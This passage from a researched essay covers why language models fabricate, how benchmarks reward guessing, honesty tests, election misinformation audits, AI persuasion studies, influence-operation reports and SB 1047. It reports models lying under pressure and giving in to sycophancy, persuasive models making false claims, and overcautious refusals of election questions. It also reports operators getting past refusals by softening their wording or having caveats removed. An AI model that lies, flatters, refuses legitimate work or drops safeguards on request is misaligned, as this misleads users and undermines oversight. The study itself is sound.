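*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 28 May 2026) gives the most developed account of how training causes fabrication. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they did the research, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining creates a pressure to fabricate and that the way developers score finished models keeps it there.

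The first part relies on a link between writing statements and sorting them. Every plausible statement on a subject is treated as either true or false, and the training text is assumed to contain only true ones. This assumption is generous, since real training text is full of mistakes. In a hypothetical sorting test, half the items are true statements, in the same proportions as in the training text, and half are false statements picked at random.

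Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to count a statement as true if its probability is higher than one divided by the number of false statements, and as false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − (number of true statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ

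The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of statements above the cut-off in the model's output and their share in the training text.

The proof deals separately with the two ways to sort statements badly. If a false statement has a probability above the cut-off, the model will write it fairly often. The reasoning is less direct when a true statement falls below the cut-off. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off about the same total probability as they have in the training text. When false statements greatly outnumber true ones, most of that probability has to go to false ones.

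A person's birthday, for example, has one true date and, ignoring leap years, 364 false ones. A model that has never seen the date gives each day a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it sorts every date as false. Its only mistake is the true date, but that date makes up half the test. Its sorting error is therefore 50%, δ is zero, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model guessing at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

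A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text very badly, with a very large δ, so pretraining would soon push it away from that behaviour. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem either, because the proof already allows for them. A model learns from such text how often writers admit ignorance about a subject, which has nothing to do with the gaps in its own information.

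This is why Kalai and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated, in the sense that its output should stop matching the statistics of its training text. A model's confidence should still match how often it is right, which is the more familiar sense of calibration.

### What facts seen once reveal

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. For arbitrary facts, the same work derives a simpler minimum for the fabrication rate, which is roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts correction terms, which total about one percentage point with a billion training examples.

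Under the theorem, a model could memorise every fact it has seen once and still fabricate at this rate, because the number of those facts serves as an estimate of how many facts it has never seen.

The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a model's training data contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who are mentioned only once. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the person appears nowhere else in the data. The next new mention is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone new, whose birthday the model has no information about.

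The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) treats the unseen answers as if they were chosen at random after training, since the training data doesn't contain them. No training method can therefore help a model predict them. The supplement also describes a model that memorises everything it sees and guesses evenly about the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the minimum the proof allows, so the bound is close to the best possible for a calibrated model in this simplified setting.

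Capitals of countries appear so often in training data that the bound for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound is higher for facts that may have only one source, such as an obituary or the minutes of a town meeting. Ines Halloran has almost no online presence, so facts about her are similarly rare. Her case is worse than the theorem's, because a question about a birthday has one right answer among 365, but any year a model gives for her suspension is wrong, since she was never suspended.

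The theorem does not explain some well-known fabrications. Chatbots have often invented academic references, yet scholars list their publications in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a bibliography. They make the same point with an old type of model that predicts each word from the two before it. After "completely out of", such a model cannot predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because the pronoun that determines the answer is too early in the sentence. It must be wrong half the time, however much text it is trained on.

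Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship directly. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the rate of invented records rose from about zero to about 50%. The final rate was lower than the share, which is consistent with the theory because the models also became less calibrated.

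The researchers then deliberately made the models less calibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut fabrication by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and this also held in some of the work on larger language models. The repetition concentrated the models' probability on facts they had already learned and taught them no new ones. The effect was significant in only six of the eight set-ups, but it is awkward for developers, who usually remove duplicates from training text. The experiments support the theory in controlled conditions, but they are not a fully independent check, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it.

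### How scoring rewards a guess

Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it has already greatly reduced fabrication. They blame what remains partly on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models and choose which version to release.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so guessing always has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know", even when the guess has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, scores real conversations out of ten, and under its instructions "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 while a fair answer containing fabrications could get a 5 or 6.

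OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the effect in two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores two percentage points higher on accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

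Now subtract a penalty for each wrong answer and leave abstentions at zero. Out of 100 questions, the scores are:

| Penalty per wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 24 − 75 = −51 | 22 − 26 = −4 |
| 3 | 24 − 225 = −201 | 22 − 78 = −56 |

The newer model overtakes the older one long before the penalty for a wrong answer reaches 1. The older model has two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones, so the scores are equal when the penalty is 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks 49 false statements do more harm than two correct answers do good should prefer the newer model.

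With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, both models score below zero, so they would lose to a program that always answered "I don't know" and scored zero. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right only 46% of the time when it answered, so it was still guessing too often for that penalty.

When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for the Nature article, the figures were somewhat different: o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and its successor got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The break-even penalty on those numbers is about 0.08, still tiny. They also told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. The newer model then got 21.8% right, overtaking the older one's 20.2%, but its errors jumped to 76.7%. Roughly, fewer than one in ten of its extra guesses were right, so most of the questions it had been declining were ones it would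 have answered wrongly.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

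In February 2026, they tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a simple method of reducing fabrication. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know". This works because invented details tend to vary from one answer to the next. When OpenAI asked a popular chatbot for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

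They ran four models through all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The table gives the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no rubric stated | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who added the check would see every model fall in rankings based on ordinary accuracy but rise in rankings that include the penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

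Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from announcing it. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check still improved all four scores. Announcing the penalty also made the models more careful without the check, and Grok 4's unaided score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when the stated penalty is zero, but in that case they replaced it with a procedure that picks the better of two answers, so that result isn't evidence about abstaining.

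The experiment shows how scores would change, but it is less certain that developers would then build different models. OpenAI has an obvious interest in an explanation that spreads the blame over everyone's leaderboards, and it could have stopped advertising accuracy on its own. Still, the incentive leaderboards create is real and would affect even a well-meaning developer.

Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer is harder, since chatbot users almost never state one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. SimpleQA counts a wrong vice-presidential term and an invented conviction as one error each. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a chatbot should make an accusation only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. CDT and EFF, who see training as a form of expression, would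 probably call the size of the penalty an editorial choice.

### How often current models fabricate

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that is now widely used, does penalise errors. Its factual questions cover fields such as law, health and software. Its net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero.

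It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or refused to answer. A rate of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the model gave false answers to 70% of all the questions.

Two Anthropic models show the difference. On the benchmark's earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate applies only to the 32.8% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 24% of the whole test. Its predecessor, Fable 5, answered 65.4% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it was wrong on about 22%. The newer model's shares of right and wrong answers both rose by just under two points, which left the net scores (right minus wrong) level. Fable 5.1 was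 more accurate, but someone who cared mainly about false statements would have called it a step back.

The top results are much better on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026 with the easiest questions removed. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

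A year earlier, Google's leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, also topped the benchmark, but with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It gave more correct answers than its rivals and almost never declined to answer. The questions have since changed, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but a fall from 88% to 11% is far too large for the new questions to explain. It is good evidence that developers can train a model to abstain if they choose to.

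A low hallucination rate alone is not enough to recommend a model, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%. Since Argon is not among the top three on net score, it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

### Accuracy without honesty

All these benchmarks compare a model's answers with the facts. Many alignment researchers care more about honesty, which they define as a match between what a model asserts and what it believes. "Believes" here means the answer the model gives consistently when the prompt doesn't favor any answer. By this definition, a model that has absorbed a myth and repeats it is honest, though inaccurate. A model is dishonest if it answers a neutral question accurately but gives the opposite answer to please a client.

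Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test to separate honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model neutral questions to establish its belief, and compare that belief with the facts to measure accuracy. To measure honesty, they then put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and compare its answer there with its earlier one. The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the pressure takes six forms, including requests for made-up statistics or disinformation and chances to defend a falsehood the model has already told.

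Larger models were more accurate on the MASK benchmark but not more honest, and leading models that did well on ordinary truthfulness tests often lied under pressure. Ren and colleagues could make models somewhat more honest by directly adjusting their internal calculations. These results suggest that fabrication won't fade simply because models learn more. How far they apply is debatable, since some of the prompts in effect instruct the model to mislead, and a model that complies may be showing obedience, which developers also train for.

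The invented suspension fits neither category well. Suppose a rival clinic gives its chatbot notes showing that Halloran's licence is in good order and tells it to win her patients. If the chatbot then tells a caller that the board suspended her, that is a lie in the MASK sense. The chatbot that the man consulted had no such notes, and if asked again, it might have given the year as 2017. It had no stable belief for its claim to match or contradict, so comparing two answers to the same question catches many fabrications but would miss a consistent lie.

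Penalties for wrong answers are meant to discourage guessing. They would do less about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, which probably results from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People who compare answers at least sometimes prefer ones that agree with them, and training then makes agreement more common. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

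Experiments have measured the loss of accuracy. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three chatbots questions in mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. In about 15% of cases, the chatbot dropped a correct answer for a wrong one. In another 2025 study, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and more sympathetic. On tasks with checkable answers, the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to confirm a false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

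The researchers in that experiment rewarded a pleasant manner, not false statements. The training worked, but it also made the models less truthful. That side effect is much closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind than a wrong birthday is.

### Is fabrication inherent?

Other researchers think fabrication is built into language models, so better scoring can only reduce it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the complaint about benchmarks but calls fabrication an "unavoidable failure" that scoring turns into a "rational" strategy. It adds that the reward models that automatically score answers in later training may favour long and confident ones, so the incentive to bluff doesn't come only from public leaderboards.

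*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, is the best-known mathematical argument that fabrication can't be eliminated. It shows that no computable model can learn every computable function, so every model will get some questions wrong. OpenAI says fabrication is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two claims are compatible, because the proof concerns a system that must answer every question correctly. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and declined everything else would never fabricate, though it would be nearly useless as a chatbot.

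The practical question is how much a model can cover before it has to make mistakes. Panigrahi and Wei (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study an abstract version of this trade-off. An algorithm sees an endless series of sentences from an unknown language and must keep producing new valid ones. If the possible languages can be numbered one, two, three and so on, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. For larger collections of languages, that may be impossible. Panigrahi and Wei show that the collections an algorithm can handle depend on the error rate allowed and how much of the language it must cover. This setting is very different from the dentist and birthday examples, because a model doesn't have an endless series of examples for a rare fact. But the result suggests that asking only whether errors are inevitable is too crude.

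The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater raise a different objection in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), borrowing Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. They argue that a language model produces plausible text, and that its true sentences come about in the same way as its false ones. In their view, "hallucination" wrongly implies that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally slips. This is a fair description of pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues would not dispute much of it. It fits later training less well. If a developer rewards a model for answering correctly and for declining to answer when it would be wrong, truth does affect what the model learns to produce, whether or not the model is indifferent to it.

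The most practical objection is commercial. Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, argued in September 2025 that people would soon abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions, and that checking confidence properly would make each answer more expensive. The man looking for a dentist might well have preferred a chatbot that always gave him an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the AA-Omniscience benchmark despite failing to give a full answer to about a third of its questions, but those questions are much harder than most of what people ask, and the benchmark doesn't measure users' patience.

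## Misinformation at the scale of elections and news

If a chatbot makes up a voter registration deadline and a user misses the real one, he loses his vote. He can't use data protection or defamation law, because a registration deadline is not personal data and a wrong one defames nobody. If the chatbot misinforms thousands of people in a close district, the error could change the election result for everyone who lives there, including those who have never used a chatbot.

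Digital rights groups tend to resist laws that let officials decide which political statements are false, since a governing party could use such a law against its critics. CDT and EFF expressed that fear about chatbots in *Garcia*. Some groups, mostly in Europe, also test chatbots on election questions and publish the mistakes. This testing is consistent with opposing such laws because an auditor can embarrass a company but has no power to silence anyone.

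### California's deepfake laws

A deepfake is a realistic but fake image, recording or video, usually of a real person. In 2024, the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California's governor signed two laws on election deepfakes that September, and Kohls sued the same day.

One law, AB 2839, barred people from distributing "materially deceptive" media about candidates before an election and allowed lawsuits against those who did. Satirists could post deepfakes if they labelled them. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Goldman (2024), in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law*, criticised both as overbroad and vague, and noted that platforms would have to accept takedown requests from anyone. This would have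 given platforms a reason to delete true posts, which was also the court's concern in Kenneth Zeran's case.

Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. He ruled that Section 230 overrode AB 2655, according to Legal Newsline, and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. Mendez accepted California's compelling interest in protecting elections, but held that AB 2839 was not the least restrictive way to do it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He also found that it discriminated "based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). The labelling rule did not make the law constitutional, because forcing a satirist to add a label is compelled speech.

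When Mendez first blocked AB 2839 in 2024, he wrote that the best remedy for election deepfakes was more speech. Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who wrote a history of Section 230, told Ars Technica that this was "exactly right", but that a narrower law against deepfakes that mislead people about how to vote might survive a court challenge. That seems a sensible place to draw the line, because an election office can prove facts such as when registration closes, whereas whether a parody is too convincing is a matter of judgment.

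Campaigns have since made far more use of the technology. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million before the 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the count in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". El-Sayed could see the advertisement and respond to it, but no opponent knows to respond when a chatbot tells one voter something false in a private conversation.

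### Audits of election and news answers

Auditors partly fill that gap by asking chatbots the questions voters might ask. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, ran an early audit from August to October 2023. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot (now called Copilot), before elections in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse. They asked how to vote, who was standing and what the polls showed. Experts from each place coded the answers to more than 1,000 prompts for errors, fabrications and evasions, according to AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections*.

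About a third of Bing Chat's answers contained factual errors. When the researchers asked on 12 September for the three latest polls in Bavaria, it put the Freie Wähler party at 4%. AlgorithmWatch reports that forecasts that day put the party between 12% and 17%. The chatbot also invented scandals about real politicians. It made these mistakes while searching the web and citing its sources, so a voter who saw the links had little reason to suspect that the figures were wrong.

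In a later audit, before state elections in Germany, AlgorithmWatch sent its questions through the interface that programmers use. OpenAI did not respond. Google replied, in a statement AlgorithmWatch published, that people normally use Gemini through its app or website, where the results could not be reproduced, and that Gemini blocked election questions as intended in Google's own tests. This was a fair objection to the method, but it also shows how hard it is for outsiders to test the product that voters use.

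The largest audit of news answers came from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that the assistants routinely misrepresent the news in every language and country tested. The main figures, listed in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, are:

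- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem;
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions;
- 20% had major accuracy problems, including made-up details and outdated information.

The 45% figure includes sourcing failures as well as false answers, so a true answer could count as a failure if it credited the wrong broadcaster. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Broadcasters also have a commercial interest in attribution, because they lose audiences to assistants that summarise their work. Still, one answer in five had a major error, and the BBC's own earlier study had found even more problems.

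The EBU and BBC's companion guide for developers lists both an over-confident tone and refusal to answer legitimate news questions as faults. By that standard, blocking every election question is a poor fix, and alignment researchers who count unnecessary refusals would agree.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 on claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The chatbots consistently pushed back, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* by Ahmed (2026), who worked on the study. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made themselves, and in follow-up tests in October, safeguards against fake election images were still weak.

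The good result on conspiracy theories may not apply to voter registration deadlines. Thousands of articles debunk the claim that voting machines were rigged, while a county's deadline may appear on only one official page. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that models will fabricate most often about facts that appear in so few places, at least when they answer without searching.

### What a model can do for a persuader

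An audit measures what an ordinary user receives. Safety researchers also want to know what happens when someone uses a model to try to change people's minds. A government or political party could use such a model for propaganda. Many safety researchers also worry that a system with its own aims could use the same ability to persuade the people responsible for checking it.

The largest experiments come from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and several universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations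 averaged nine minutes. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

In the average set-up, a conversation shifted people's views by about nine points. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model for one model, and 52% more persuasive for another. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released months apart and thought to be about the same size, differed by 3.5 points, so later training seems to matter more than size.

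The researchers also trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change the participant's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to about nine, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's. A campaign group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot and run it without any company's permission.

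Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies the researchers tried. It was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to persuade. Emotional stories and appeals to the participant's moral values were less effective. The researchers then used a language model to check 466,769 of the claims, after testing its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions produced a smaller share of accurate claims. Only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

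In the most persuasive set-ups, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. Across all set-ups, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16%. The most persuasive set-ups therefore produced six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A better explanation for the falsehoods is that models run short of good facts when they try to supply so many. An alignment researcher would see this as another case where training or instructions aimed at one quality damage another, as when chatbots trained to sound warm became less truthful. The size of the damage varied, though, and selecting replies for persuasiveness cut accuracy by only about two points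 in the open-weight models.

A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and it beat the canvassers by 5.9 points.

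AI lost this advantage when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

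### Influence campaigns in 2026

Developers can observe some real attempts at persuasion because propagandists use their chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the accounts they ban. Both companies rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. The table lists some of the campaigns from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

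| Campaign | What it produced | Reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts criticising US data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons on X | One | OpenAI |
| Pro-government campaign in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | One | Anthropic |
| French advertising agency working for unknown clients | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two | Anthropic |
| Turkish firm targeting voters in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two | Anthropic |
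| Russian accounts promoting a supposed think tank | Social media posts, with Telegram channels of 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three | OpenAI |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts and posts | Four | Anthropic |

Most of this content drew little or no response from real people. The campaign with the highest rating already had an audience through a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up in 2017. AI saved the campaign's operator the cost of writers. In October, OpenAI disclosed that Iranian operatives had placed almost 100 invented stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets, relying on real editors to distribute them.

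These reports cover only the campaigns that companies detect, so the most successful covert campaign might never appear in any of them. Anthropic can often see operators preparing a campaign on Claude, but once the campaign goes live, it has to rely on research in public sources, news reports and data from across the industry. OpenAI notes that China's strategy emphasises locally run open-weight models.

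OpenAI also had a stake in its June findings because it needs the data centres that the Chinese accounts were attacking. It acknowledged that the accounts were exploiting genuine public concerns and found no sign that they had shifted opinion. Even so, residents who oppose a data centre have good reason to worry that its supporters will call them dupes of Beijing.

Alignment researchers want to address fabrication by training models to express doubt. This helps people who want the truth, but a propagandist can delete the caveats. Anthropic's report describes a user connected to Russian state media who had Claude write up claims. Claude marked some of them as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

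### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure appeals to free-expression lawyers, at least when the law doesn't force it on satirists, because it adds information without removing speech. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Covert campaigns will not label their work anyway. Disclosure is more useful when it tells voters who is responsible. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the candidate does not endorse. If a chatbot discloses whose it is, a voter can at least ask the candidate about the promise.

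Media literacy seems to offer little protection against a fluent chatbot, given how badly participants did at noticing false claims. Teaching people to distrust everything would also do harm. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt what is real. Teaching voters to confirm deadlines and polling places with the election office is more modest and probably more achievable.

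Giving researchers access to data would help with the problem Google pointed out, that an outside test may not match what users see. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce risks to elections, and lets approved researchers request data from them. But the UK AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share most transcripts from its persuasion experiments. One reason, which a privacy lawyer would give, is that the transcripts often contain personal data. The other, which a safety researcher would give, is that someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

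Safety researchers tend to look for limits inside the model, and these do stop some requests. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Claude refused to name real people as militants for the operator in the Central African Republic, who attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. The Malaysian campaign's operators got around refusals by negotiating milder wording. People can also remove the limits from an open-weight model.

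Such limits also give developers political power. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that a company could tilt an election by choosing which positions its model will argue for. Digital rights groups would object to a government doing this, and a company that supplies both parties' chatbots could do it with less public scrutiny.

Monitoring has the best record of these remedies against covert campaigns, since OpenAI and Anthropic used it to find most of the accounts they banned. But it requires companies to examine what users type, which privacy advocates resist. It also doesn't help the man who got the wrong registration deadline, because nobody in his conversation is misusing the chatbot. Audits and better training are more likely to help him.

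### Has AI misinformation changed votes?

The evidence that chatbots can change beliefs is now strong. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. These points measure how far people moved on the 0–100 scale, not the percentage who changed sides.

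Fewer studies deal with candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one from 2025 in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Harris or Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This was a shift in stated preference, which may not change how people vote.

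All these participants had agreed to join a study, and most would probably not spend ten minutes arguing about tax policy with a campaign's chatbot at home. Hackenburg and both sets of colleagues regard this as a major limit on real-world influence. Most of the campaigns described in the threat reports found no audience, which supports their view. AlgorithmWatch itself called the hype about AI and elections "somewhat overblown" in 2024, a few months after publishing its findings on Bing Chat.

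Voters now turn to chatbots on their own. Xinhua reported that in a survey by a political consultants' foundation, one in five respondents said they planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about 40% had already received election details in an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source, but someone looking up an election date may not think about the source's credibility.

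None of these studies identifies an election that AI misinformation decided. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, because nobody has measured the effect of ordinary errors. The audits count wrong answers but don't track the people who receive them. In the experiments, which do track people, the researchers choose the chatbot's goal. To measure the effect of ordinary errors, researchers would need to know what a sample of voters asked, what the chatbot told them and whether they then voted. The questions and answers are in the companies' chat logs, which privacy advocates have good reasons to want kept closed.

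## Disputes over model rules, age checks and monitoring

Many safety measures reduce privacy or openness, as research on voters' chat logs does. A company can't keep children off a chatbot without finding out who is a child. It can't report a planned shooting without examining conversations, and it can't switch off a dangerous model once other people have copies. Safety advocates have therefore supported rules that give companies, parents or officials more information about users or more control over models, and digital rights groups have resisted many of them.

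### SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. Its sponsors included Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The sponsors wanted developers to prevent disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. As Kohler (2024) explains in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, their developers would have had to:

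- publish a safety plan and take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling such a disaster;
- assess each model before using or releasing it;
- protect it against theft and unsafe modification;
- keep the ability to shut down any copies they controlled;
- hire an outside auditor every year.

EFF (2024) had responded to an earlier draft in March with a letter marked "support if amended". It supported CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would help people outside the largest companies develop AI, and wanted Wiener to remove the rest of the bill.

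EFF's main complaint was that the draft bill was vague. The bill counted a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as a safety incident, but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It also required developers to rule out threats of "comparable severity" to the listed disasters, and EFF asked who would decide what was comparable. EFF expected that only the richest companies could work out how to comply.

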